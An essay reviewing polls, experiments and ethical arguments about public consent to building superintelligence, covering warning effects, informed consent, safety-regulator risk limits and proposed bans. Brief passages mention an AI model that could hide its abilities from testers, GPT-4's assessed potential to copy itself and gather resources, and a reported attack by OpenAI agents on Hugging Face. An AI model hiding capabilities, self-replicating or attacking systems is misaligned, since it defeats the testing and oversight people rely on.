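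The public's conditions for accepting AI concern jobs as well as safety. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey of 11 countries from spring 2024. In every country, a majority wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. When the survey described AI in the workplace, demand for strict rules was highest if jobs disappeared without bringing firms extra profit, and fell sharply if AI also created new jobs. This pattern held across the political spectrum, so a company that wanted public consent would have to explain who gains from its product as well as how it will prevent a catastrophe.

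Polls are much better at showing that the public has not consented than at showing what would win its consent. If 77% of people want companies to slow down or stop until someone has evaluated their systems, the companies cannot claim that the public agrees to the current pace. Even when CBS asked a less leading question, only 44% wanted to keep that pace or go faster.

It is harder to tell what people would accept if they had time to think. Rethink Priorities, a research group that tested questions about an AI pause in 2023, warned that such questions may produce "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot about something they have never considered. The subject is more familiar now, but respondents still have only a few seconds to weigh possible benefits such as a cure for cancer against the possible end of the world. In a survey for the European Commission, more than 60% of Europeans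 said they did not feel informed about the possible risks of using AI in scientific research, a much narrower subject than superintelligence.

People may also resign themselves to AI development because they think they have no say in it. The Future of Life Institute's survey found that a majority expected developers to build superhuman AI, even though most respondents wanted a pause. Saying that AI will happen anyway is a forecast, and whether such resignation could ever count as consent is a moral question.

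Researchers could test public consent better by giving a random group of people several days, evidence from both sides and the chance to question experts. They could then ask what chance of catastrophe the group would accept, for which benefits, and who should decide. The September polls measured how worried people were and how fast they thought companies should go, which are easier questions to answer by telephone.

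## Experiments on how warnings change opinion

Unlike the September polls, an experiment can isolate the effect of a warning. Researchers recruit a few thousand people, and a computer picks at random which of them will read the warning. If the two groups are large enough, they will be nearly alike in age, politics and what they have seen on the news. So if the people who read the warning end up more worried than the others, by more than chance would explain, the warning caused the difference.

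These experiments give up some realism. Participants read the text because researchers pay them to, and they usually answer questions a few minutes later. Outside an experiment, many people would scroll past the warning or see it next to a reply calling it a hoax.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The largest of these experiments tested the claim that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three studies with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered all three studies, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they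 couldn't change them afterwards to fit the results.

Each participant was in one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines: one group read about existential threats from AI, another about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of *The New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

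Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question might mix up a harm's probability with its severity, so participants in the second study rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Participants in the third study answered all three questions.

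The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. That is as if about a quarter of the readers had each moved up by one point. Their ratings of present harms changed as follows, compared with people who read nothing:

| Question about present harms | First study | Second study | Third study |
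|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of these figures could be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and even if all of them were false, about three would pass the usual statistical test by luck. After a correction for this, only the rise of 0.18 in the first study is clearly significant.

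The fall of 0.42 is the only sign that warnings distract people from present harms. Readers in the second study thought these harms would matter less if they happened, and the result only just missed significance after the correction. But Hoes and Gilardi ran a larger third study, partly to check the earlier results, and it found a small rise on the same question. If extinction warnings make people care less about present harms, the effect is too small or too unreliable for these studies to detect. In every group, people also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

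Hoes and Gilardi don't seem to have wanted to help the people who warn about extinction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that Hoes referred to "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result.

### The part of the charge that survives

That essay goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments refute only a claim about individual psychology, that people who have just read about extinction care less about biased software or lost jobs. Hoes summarized the findings more carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that the long-term discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

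Critics such as Jack Stilgoe are more concerned about what regulators spend their time on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI as if it were human, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals. It leaves open whether such talk affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

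A warning about extinction could draw attention and money away from present harms without changing anyone's opinion. In the experiments, reading about extinction took participants a few minutes and didn't make them give up anything they cared about. But legislators' time, front pages and research budgets are limited, so an item about extinction may push out one about facial recognition even if the editor worries about both. An experiment could come closer to these conditions by comparing newspaper readers who read about extinction with those who read about present harms, since a newspaper that prints more of one has less space for the other. To find out about funding, researchers would have to track spending, for example by checking whether foundations that took up extinction then spent less on present harms.

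### Fearful and hopeful warnings

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment on the tone of warnings, conducted with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. ("X-risk" means existential risk.) Three groups each read an article explaining that AI was advancing rapidly and might cause a catastrophe if bad people misused it or it got out of control. One article focused on the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. A fourth group served as the control.

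The fearful article raised people's sense of danger the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. It also increased support the most for a six-month pause on some AI development.

Support for a federal agency to regulate AI followed a different pattern. All three articles increased it, the hopeful one slightly more than the others, but the differences between them could be chance. The data therefore don't establish that hope works better for regulation, though anyone who reads only the automatic summary under Johanna's post will think it does.

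Johanna suggests that fear does make people want regulation, but that readers found the fearful article less credible, while the hopeful one left them thinking that regulation would work. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main results. People were randomly assigned an article, but not how frightened or convinced they felt, and those already nervous about AI may also have been keener on regulation. Johanna wrote only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles may have affected the results. Johanna acknowledges the study's faults, including that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

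In an older experiment, part of a nationally representative survey, Brewer and Wilson of the University of Delaware found that people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, made no difference by themselves. Because one text praised AI and the other warned against it, the gap in support can't show which text changed people's minds.

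### What happens when someone argues back

Most people who hear an extinction warning will eventually hear someone dispute it. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, found almost by accident that this can matter a lot. Its paper *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or largely take away its power, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then gave their estimate again.

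In the first poll, counterarguments appeared under each argument. Many participants called the argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimate. Twenty-one people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and twelve left it unchanged. If people had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 polls.

In the main poll, AI Impacts left out the counterarguments. 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3%. Chance alone would produce a split like that in about one in 15 polls, so even an unopposed argument had a small and somewhat uncertain effect.

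AI Impacts compared different people in different rounds instead of assigning the counterarguments at random within a single poll. It also found that people changed their answers much more often when they gave them on a slider. It calls the work "small and scrappy". Still, the first result suggests that experiments with one-sided texts overstate how much a warning can change opinion in a public debate.

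One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. Participants read that it would explain how AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. They rated it the third most compelling argument, though it was the third worst at raising their estimates. This is a good reason to distrust studies that ask people how persuasive they find a message without checking whether it persuaded them.

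The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, was the least effective at raising estimates. A reader of the post offered a likely explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of how seriously experts take extinction, but participants had started with a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so the expert figure gave many of them a reason to worry less.

### Which message would make people act?

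In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

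Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk was the last-ranked theme overall, and came last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. Its best rank was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at separating messages that people would all rate as "quite important" on an ordinary scale, but it can only rank them. Without a control group that read no messages, it can't show how many people each one would persuade, so the top message might persuade few people and the bottom one could still persuade many. Participants also judged how compelling the messages were, and AI Impacts' decoy shows how far such judgements can differ from real persuasion. With only three messages per theme, a single weak one can noticeably lower the theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

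Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why messages about extinction do badly: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The first reason doesn't fit the results very well. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people, yet messages about them did better, and focus groups that discussed children kept bringing up teenagers who had died by suicide. The third reason fits better, because most people know someone who has lost a job but have no experience of superintelligence.

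Two of the organisations behind the test, the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, are not neutral about its use. The paper argues that the public needs to be mobilised to demand limits on AI, and its writers count themselves among those moved by "early warnings of mortal danger". They had no obvious reason to want warnings of extinction to come last in the test. But they had already concluded from their own polling that campaigns should talk about jobs and children, so the result supported advice they were ready to give.

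### Before and after, with no control group

In March 2026, Nate Soares had an hour at Harvard to make the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered counterarguments and questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote together, compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after the event.

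Attendees' average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people didn't change their answer. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, so a move to the next range was enough to shift it by 20 points. Agreement with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

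Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Two people are too few to show that experts found the talk unconvincing, though it evidently didn't alarm them.

The news can't have changed much in an hour, so the study avoids the main problem with comparing polls taken weeks apart. But without a control group, it can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of being at the event. People may feel they ought to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll, and answering the same question twice can change the answer. People who go to an evening event for a book with that title are also unusual. Their initial estimate was ten times the AI researchers' median of 5%, though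 the Harvard question asked the audience to assume that companies would go largely unimpeded. Soares, the speaker and a co-author of the study, runs an institute that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used the same design for one part of a better-controlled study. They gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of published articles, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society. Their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if opinion had shifted than if it hadn't (the Bayes factor). The readers also had less confidence in safety testing, but Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after, so some of that change may come from the questions.

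The packet did not clearly change readers' views on whether people might lose control of AI, and it barely changed their expectations about AI replacing human workers. The other 718 participants read neutral articles. Some of these described AI as something that thinks and decides, but that wording made little or no difference. If warnings do frighten people, it is probably because of their content rather than because they make software sound like a person.

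Other studies mostly report that people are more concerned after reading about AI risk. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about AI risk, and every story raised concern. Noah C. Wilson, who organises work on AI safety, had people read a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 52% were moderately or much more concerned afterwards. Neither result shows how long the concern lasted.

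### Company chiefs or a real incident

Focus groups are even weaker evidence of causation, but they can reveal things nobody thought to test. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August, in which liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script said people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

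In the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says dangers that had looked like fearmongering now seemed real.

That result would be important if it held up, because it suggests that an incident report can do more to change opinion than a chief executive's warning. But the second round had different participants, and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script. It had dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part. It was also developing a case for regulation, and it calls the optimistic script the "opposition", so it was looking for what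 worked for one side.

### Why the results seem to clash

Extinction warnings raise worry in some of these studies but rank last in another. Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different outcomes.

| Study | Worry about catastrophe | Support for rules or priority | Readiness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Rose | Not a main result | Not a main result |
| Johanna | Rose most after the fearful article | Rose after all three articles | Rose slightly after the fearful and hopeful articles |
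| AI Impacts | Fell with counterarguments, rose slightly without | Not asked | Not asked |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not asked | Not asked | Extinction last of six themes |
| Harvard event | Rose | Rose from 93% to 96% | Not asked |
| Engagious | Rose after the Hugging Face story | High with or without worry | Not asked |

An extinction warning can frighten people more than no warning does and still move them to act less than a message about jobs would. This also fits Jain's finding that most voters who think extinction likely don't treat AI as a top issue. Johanna's participants said they were slightly more willing to read up on the risks and talk about them, but stated intentions are weak evidence of action. Hoes and Gilardi invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to action, although their article focuses on people's beliefs.

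Support for rules doesn't depend on fear of extinction either. Engagious found that participants backed six specific policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that reading about deceptive uses of AI in elections made people more willing to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Even in the control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban. Warnings about present harms can therefore build support for stopping AI altogether. This suggests that they conflict less with warnings about extinction than the charge of distraction implies.

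Differences in what the studies measured can't fully explain their conflicting results. Participants in the AI Impacts poll and at the Harvard event all estimated a probability and were given counterarguments, yet estimates fell in the poll and rose at the event. One reason may be that Soares could answer Kestin, whereas the poll included no replies to the counterarguments. A reader of AI Impacts' post proposed adding a reply to each one to see whether estimates would still fall. That experiment would be cheap, and it would teach us more about public debate than another test of a one-sided article.

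### The experiments nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have attributed the same extinction warning to a company chief for some readers and to an independent scientist for others. Yet critics who call the warnings a sales pitch assume that the speaker matters. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* had voters react to quotations from Altman and other public figures, but removed the names so that voters would judge only the words. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found in two experiments that messages about scientific agreement raised support for beneficial AI, but supporting beneficial AI is different from believing a warning. Scientists may not have a large advantage over company chiefs, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center has found that Americans view AI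 scientists more negatively than scientists in general.

Inevitability claims are just as poorly tested. Leach argues that a belief in inevitability led a senator to dismiss a pause, but she inferred this from transcripts. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), part of a project that included surveys and interviews with 8,255 American adults, advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm, but this advice concerns harm in general and does not test the inevitability claim. The closest study on obsolescence is Heinrich and Witko's *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*. They told people how technology would affect certain kinds of work and examined their views on regulation, but losing a job to a machine is a much smaller change than people no longer being needed at all.

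One experiment could cover all three gaps. Participants would read a short warning that varied in three ways: the speaker (a company chief, an independent scientist or nobody named), the threat (extinction or obsolescence), and whether the text ended by saying that nobody can stop it. There would be twelve versions, plus a control group that read about something else. For extinction, the researchers could use a real statement, since Altman and Bengio signed the same sentence in 2023. For obsolescence, they might have to invent one, and if so they should explain this to participants afterwards.

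With 400 people in each of the 13 groups, the experiment would need 5,200 participants, about half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The smallest effect that it would have an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is roughly:

2.8 × √(2 / n)

Here n is the number of people on each side of a comparison. By comparing two groups of 400, researchers could detect a difference as small as about 0.2 standard deviations. To test the effect of the inevitability claim, they could compare all 2,400 people who read it with the 2,400 who read a warning without it, and detect a difference as small as about 0.08.

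The inevitability claim might well increase fear and reduce support for rules at the same time. Johanna's results are slight evidence of this, because people who thought regulation would work were more likely to want it, and a reader who believes that nobody can stop superintelligence has little reason to expect regulation to work. The researchers should ask participants how worried they are, whether they support a law and whether they think it could succeed, and give them a chance to write to a legislator. They should also ask again a month later, when most participants will have forgotten the text.

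## Whether warning the public amounts to its consent

People can believe a warning without agreeing to the danger it describes. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it starts to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. By asking, he warns them and gives them a chance to say no. Häggström notes that Sam Altman has asked very few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives his products might endanger.

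### What informed consent requires

Medicine has the most developed rules on consent. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges issued in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, made voluntary consent essential to research on people. Informed consent today usually requires the doctor to disclose the risks, the likely benefits and the alternatives, and the patient to understand them, be free from pressure and be able to refuse.

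AI executives have met part of the disclosure condition by naming dangers and sometimes putting a figure on them. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety in Britain, believes the public should be told accurately about important industrial risks and how companies control them. AI executives have disclosed much less about control. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in the technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks." The developer of a new drug would normally have to do such research before selling it.

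Understanding is harder to achieve. A surgeon can ask a patient to repeat the risks and correct any mistakes, but nobody can do that with eight billion people. The warnings are also easy to misread. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% covered several kinds of catastrophe, but in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Émile Torres, a philosopher who specialises in human extinction, gives 25% as the chance that AI kills everyone. People who know less about the subject will probably misread the figure too.

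The companies also put pressure on the public when they warn that someone worse will build superintelligence if they don't. Having only bad options doesn't rule out consent, since a cancer patient can freely agree to a dangerous operation. But the surgeon didn't cause the cancer, whereas the companies are helping to create the race they cite as a reason to accept their products.

Of the conditions for consent, warnings fall furthest short on the power to refuse. Someone who hears Amodei's estimate and objects has no formal way to refuse, and giving up chatbots would not remove the risk. When companies call the technology inevitable, they tell such people that their objection makes no difference. If a doctor told a patient that an operation would go ahead whatever he decided, his signature would show only that he had been informed. Textual studies disagree about how often companies make the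 inevitability claim, but it undermines consent whenever they do.

If superintelligence is inevitable, nobody can refuse it, so no company can claim that the public has accepted it. If it isn't, people who call it inevitable are misinforming the public about the option it most needs to know about, which is refusal. In both cases, a company remains responsible for its own decision to build superintelligence.

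A warning doesn't have to include this claim. Geoffrey Hinton recently said Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He may be wrong about the deadline, but he is telling people they can still refuse.

### The argument that building it now wrongs people

Critics can turn the lack of consent into a moral argument:

1. Building superintelligence with today's methods exposes nearly everyone to a substantial risk of death.
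2. Exposing people to such a risk wrongs them, unless they agree or someone entitled to decide for them accepts it.
3. The people exposed have not agreed, and nobody entitled to decide for them has accepted the risk.
4. Building superintelligence now therefore wrongs them.

Häggström defends the first premise. He puts the current risk well above 10 percent and argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He thinks they can't, because no finite set of tests covers every situation that may arise in use, and a clever enough model could hide its abilities from the testers.

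Torres, who wrote in 2025 of being "quite skeptical" of predictions that AI will kill everyone, argues instead in Truthdig from what the executives themselves believe. If the head of a fertiliser company in Toronto announced a new compound that, by his own estimate, might explode and kill everyone in North America, the authorities would hurry to stop him without waiting to learn whether he was right. The comparison supports a charge of recklessness, just as firing a gun you think may be loaded is wrong even if the chamber is empty. But if the compound could never have exploded, nobody was in danger, so the charge doesn't by itself establish the first premise.

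The second premise has wide support. Torres observes that nearly everyone, including most people who think human extinction would be good, agrees that it would be bad to cause it by killing people against their will. Contractualists, who think an act is wrong if it breaks a rule that nobody could reasonably reject, can reach a similar conclusion, because people could reasonably reject a rule that let private companies risk their lives without asking them.

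Much depends on what "substantial" means. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of killing him, because crossing the street is far more dangerous. It is less clear whether a one-in-a-million chance would be acceptable. That chance multiplied by eight billion people gives an average of 8,000 deaths, but philosophers disagree about whether to trust such calculations when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous.

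The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and gives his own as 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity's chance of survival would fall below half after 35 releases.

To support the third premise, Torres argues that the companies have never asked people whether they want the technology. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he were an outsider, he would want to know why the people at OpenAI got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never set up the board. Torres calls the promise a lie, but Altman may have meant it and later dropped the plan.

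In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore lists several cases in which AI companies consulted the public, but in none of them did a company ask whether it should build superintelligence. In 2023 Anthropic helped to collect principles for a model's behaviour from roughly 1,000 Americans, and OpenAI paid ten teams to try out ways of gathering public input. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of its users, in 159 countries, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

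### Ordinary technologies and elected governments

Defenders of the companies can reply that no technology has ever had everyone's consent. Häggström accepts this, citing the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Nobody could build a railway or a power station if each person had a veto. But without a veto individuals can't opt out, so Hansson thinks the phrase "informed consent" no longer applies. Häggström concludes that the medical model of consent doesn't suit large engineering projects, but that AI companies still need democratic consent from the population as a whole.

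The reply therefore defeats a demand for unanimous consent, but few critics make that demand. In his later essay *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks only for "consent from a solid majority of the world's population". Most familiar technologies are also far less dangerous than superintelligence might be, and voters can tighten the rules on them after an accident.

A better reply is that elected governments can accept risks on their citizens' behalf. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes how the British government did this for Canvey Island, where people lived near a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, the operators made improvements, and ministers then judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. Some residents may have disagreed, but people they could vote out made the decision in public.

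Governments can also refuse a risk that experts consider acceptable. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license companies that run adventure activities. Such deaths were historically rare, but the public consultation had shown that people wanted licensing.

Congress has not debated an official estimate of the risk from superintelligence or decided how much is tolerable, so the American case bears little resemblance to Canvey Island. A claim that the government has already authorised superintelligence could rest on the election of President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, and on the lack of a law forbidding companies to build it. But Americans couldn't consent on behalf of the roughly 96% of people who live elsewhere. Häggström thinks democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign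 and voters were well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither.

### People who would die waiting

Refusing superintelligence could also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

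In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When *x* is the chance of that, building it raises life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The inequality holds for any *x* below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

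The model also compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it, whereas many critics want to wait until it is safer. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived. About 62 million people would then die during a year's delay. Each percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths, so the delay would save more people than it lost if it cut the risk by at least 0.8 points. In many of Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course also includes a delay, with developers reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full use.

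Bostrom's comparison with surgery also helps his opponents, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that would probably lengthen the patient's life. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, never mentions consent. It examines only the interests of people alive today, and in the paper's forum discussion, someone who appears to be Bostrom adds that he wouldn't endorse this standpoint all things considered.

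Comparing humanity to a single patient also hides differences between people. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick gain most from speed, while the young and healthy have less to lose by waiting. A dying woman who wants to take the gamble could fairly complain that nobody asked her before banning it. But a ban would leave her with an illness she already had, whereas a company that built superintelligence would put healthy people in a new danger. Under many moral theories, failing to rescue someone is less serious than endangering them, though a strict utilitarian would count only the deaths. Patients do not normally have a right to a cure if developing it exposes everyone else to a 10% chance of death.

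### A hundred times the tolerable limit

Safety regulators have had to decide how much risk people may impose on others, so their limits offer a rough standard for AI. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues report in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry widely uses HSE's 2001 guidance, and their title suggests that industry often misapplies it.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly over the ten years, a 10% chance comes to:

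1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105 a year

This is about 1 in 95. When the public has to bear a risk for the good of society, HSE sets the upper limit at 1 in 10,000 a year, about a hundred times lower.

| Risk of death to an average person | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Extinction by AI, if the chance is 10% in ten years | about 1 in 95 |
| All ordinary causes, averaged over a lifetime | about 1 in 100 |
| Extinction by AI, if the chance is 10% in a century | about 1 in 950 |
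| HSE's upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE's upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE's guideline for a very low risk | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Use of gas in Great Britain, 1994–99 | 1 in 1,510,000 |

If Hubinger is right, AI roughly doubles the average person's chance of dying in a given year. Not all 10% estimates cover a decade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) attributes a figure of around 10% to many experts without giving a period. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, which includes some outcomes besides extinction. A 10% chance of extinction over a century would still mean an annual risk about ten times HSE's limit.

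Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, whereas HSE applies its limits to hazards that engineers can measure, such as gas explosions, or can at least calculate from the failure rates of pipes and valves. HSE calls the limits guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, and says they seldom decide a case because most industries do much better than the limits require.

This weakens the comparison, but mainly by making the figure of a hundred unreliable. To meet the limit, the chance of extinction over ten years would have to be below about 0.1%. No AI company has shown that it is, though people who find the idea fanciful may think so. HSE says people tolerate risks on the understanding that someone has assessed them properly, using the best scientific evidence or advice available. A chemical company would be unlikely to get permission to operate by arguing that its own engineer's alarming estimate was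 only a guess.

The comparison is also too lenient in one respect, because the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to each individual's risk of death, and those deaths mostly happen separately. HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It designed that rule for chemical works and similar sites, but a sensible limit on the risk of killing everyone would surely be stricter. HSE accepts that society may find some consequences too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood".

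Bostrom's supporters could answer that superintelligence might remove most of the ordinary 1 in 100 risk. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more. However, the risk from electricity is roughly one in a million. Above the upper limit, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. The limit protects individuals from being sacrificed for a net benefit, so someone who thinks only the net benefit matters has no reason to accept it.

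### What would count as a "no"

A procedure for obtaining consent has to specify which answer would stop the companies. In October 2025, researchers and public figures published the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 70,000 signatures. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. They include Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the former national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

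The Statement makes prohibition the default. The prohibition would stay in place if the public were divided or indifferent, or if the public were enthusiastic but scientists still had doubts. The companies therefore bear the burden of persuasion, as a doctor does with a patient. But the Statement sets no threshold for "strong" support, and doesn't specify whose support counts or who would measure it. Readers might disagree about whether a 60% vote in the United States would be enough or whether a majority in every country would be needed. Current polls would not come close to meeting either standard, but a company with billions of dollars to spend on persuasion might one day produce a favourable poll.

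Legislation would give a refusal legal force. The Sanders-Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also impose a pause on other advanced AI, after which developers would need a new federal department's approval to deploy it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Several AI company employees support it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

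Congress would reject superintelligence by passing the bill, and the department could later reject individual systems. A vote against the bill would not amount to consent, because legislators might oppose it over the penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison. If the public later changed its mind about superintelligence, its only option under the bill would be to persuade a later Congress to repeal the ban.

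It is also unclear what Americans would be refusing. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrows this to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The broader wording might cover models that people already use.

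Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and deliberate, could produce a better-informed answer. Landemore proposes to start with a quick worldwide consultation through chatbots, continue with live online discussions, and finish with national assemblies, referendums where possible, and a global assembly. Participants would say what AI should never be allowed to do, and could include superintelligence. The result would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments regularly break but critics can still cite as a standard.

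The chatbot stage would also depend on the companies whose plans the public was judging. Landemore admits that AI models are not neutral summarisers, since *The Economist* found that their values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a later proposal by Landemore and the Taiwanese diplomat Audrey Tang (2026), calls for a global assembly independent of companies and governments. The assembly would help to set the speed of development, so a "no" there would mean that development should go more slowly.

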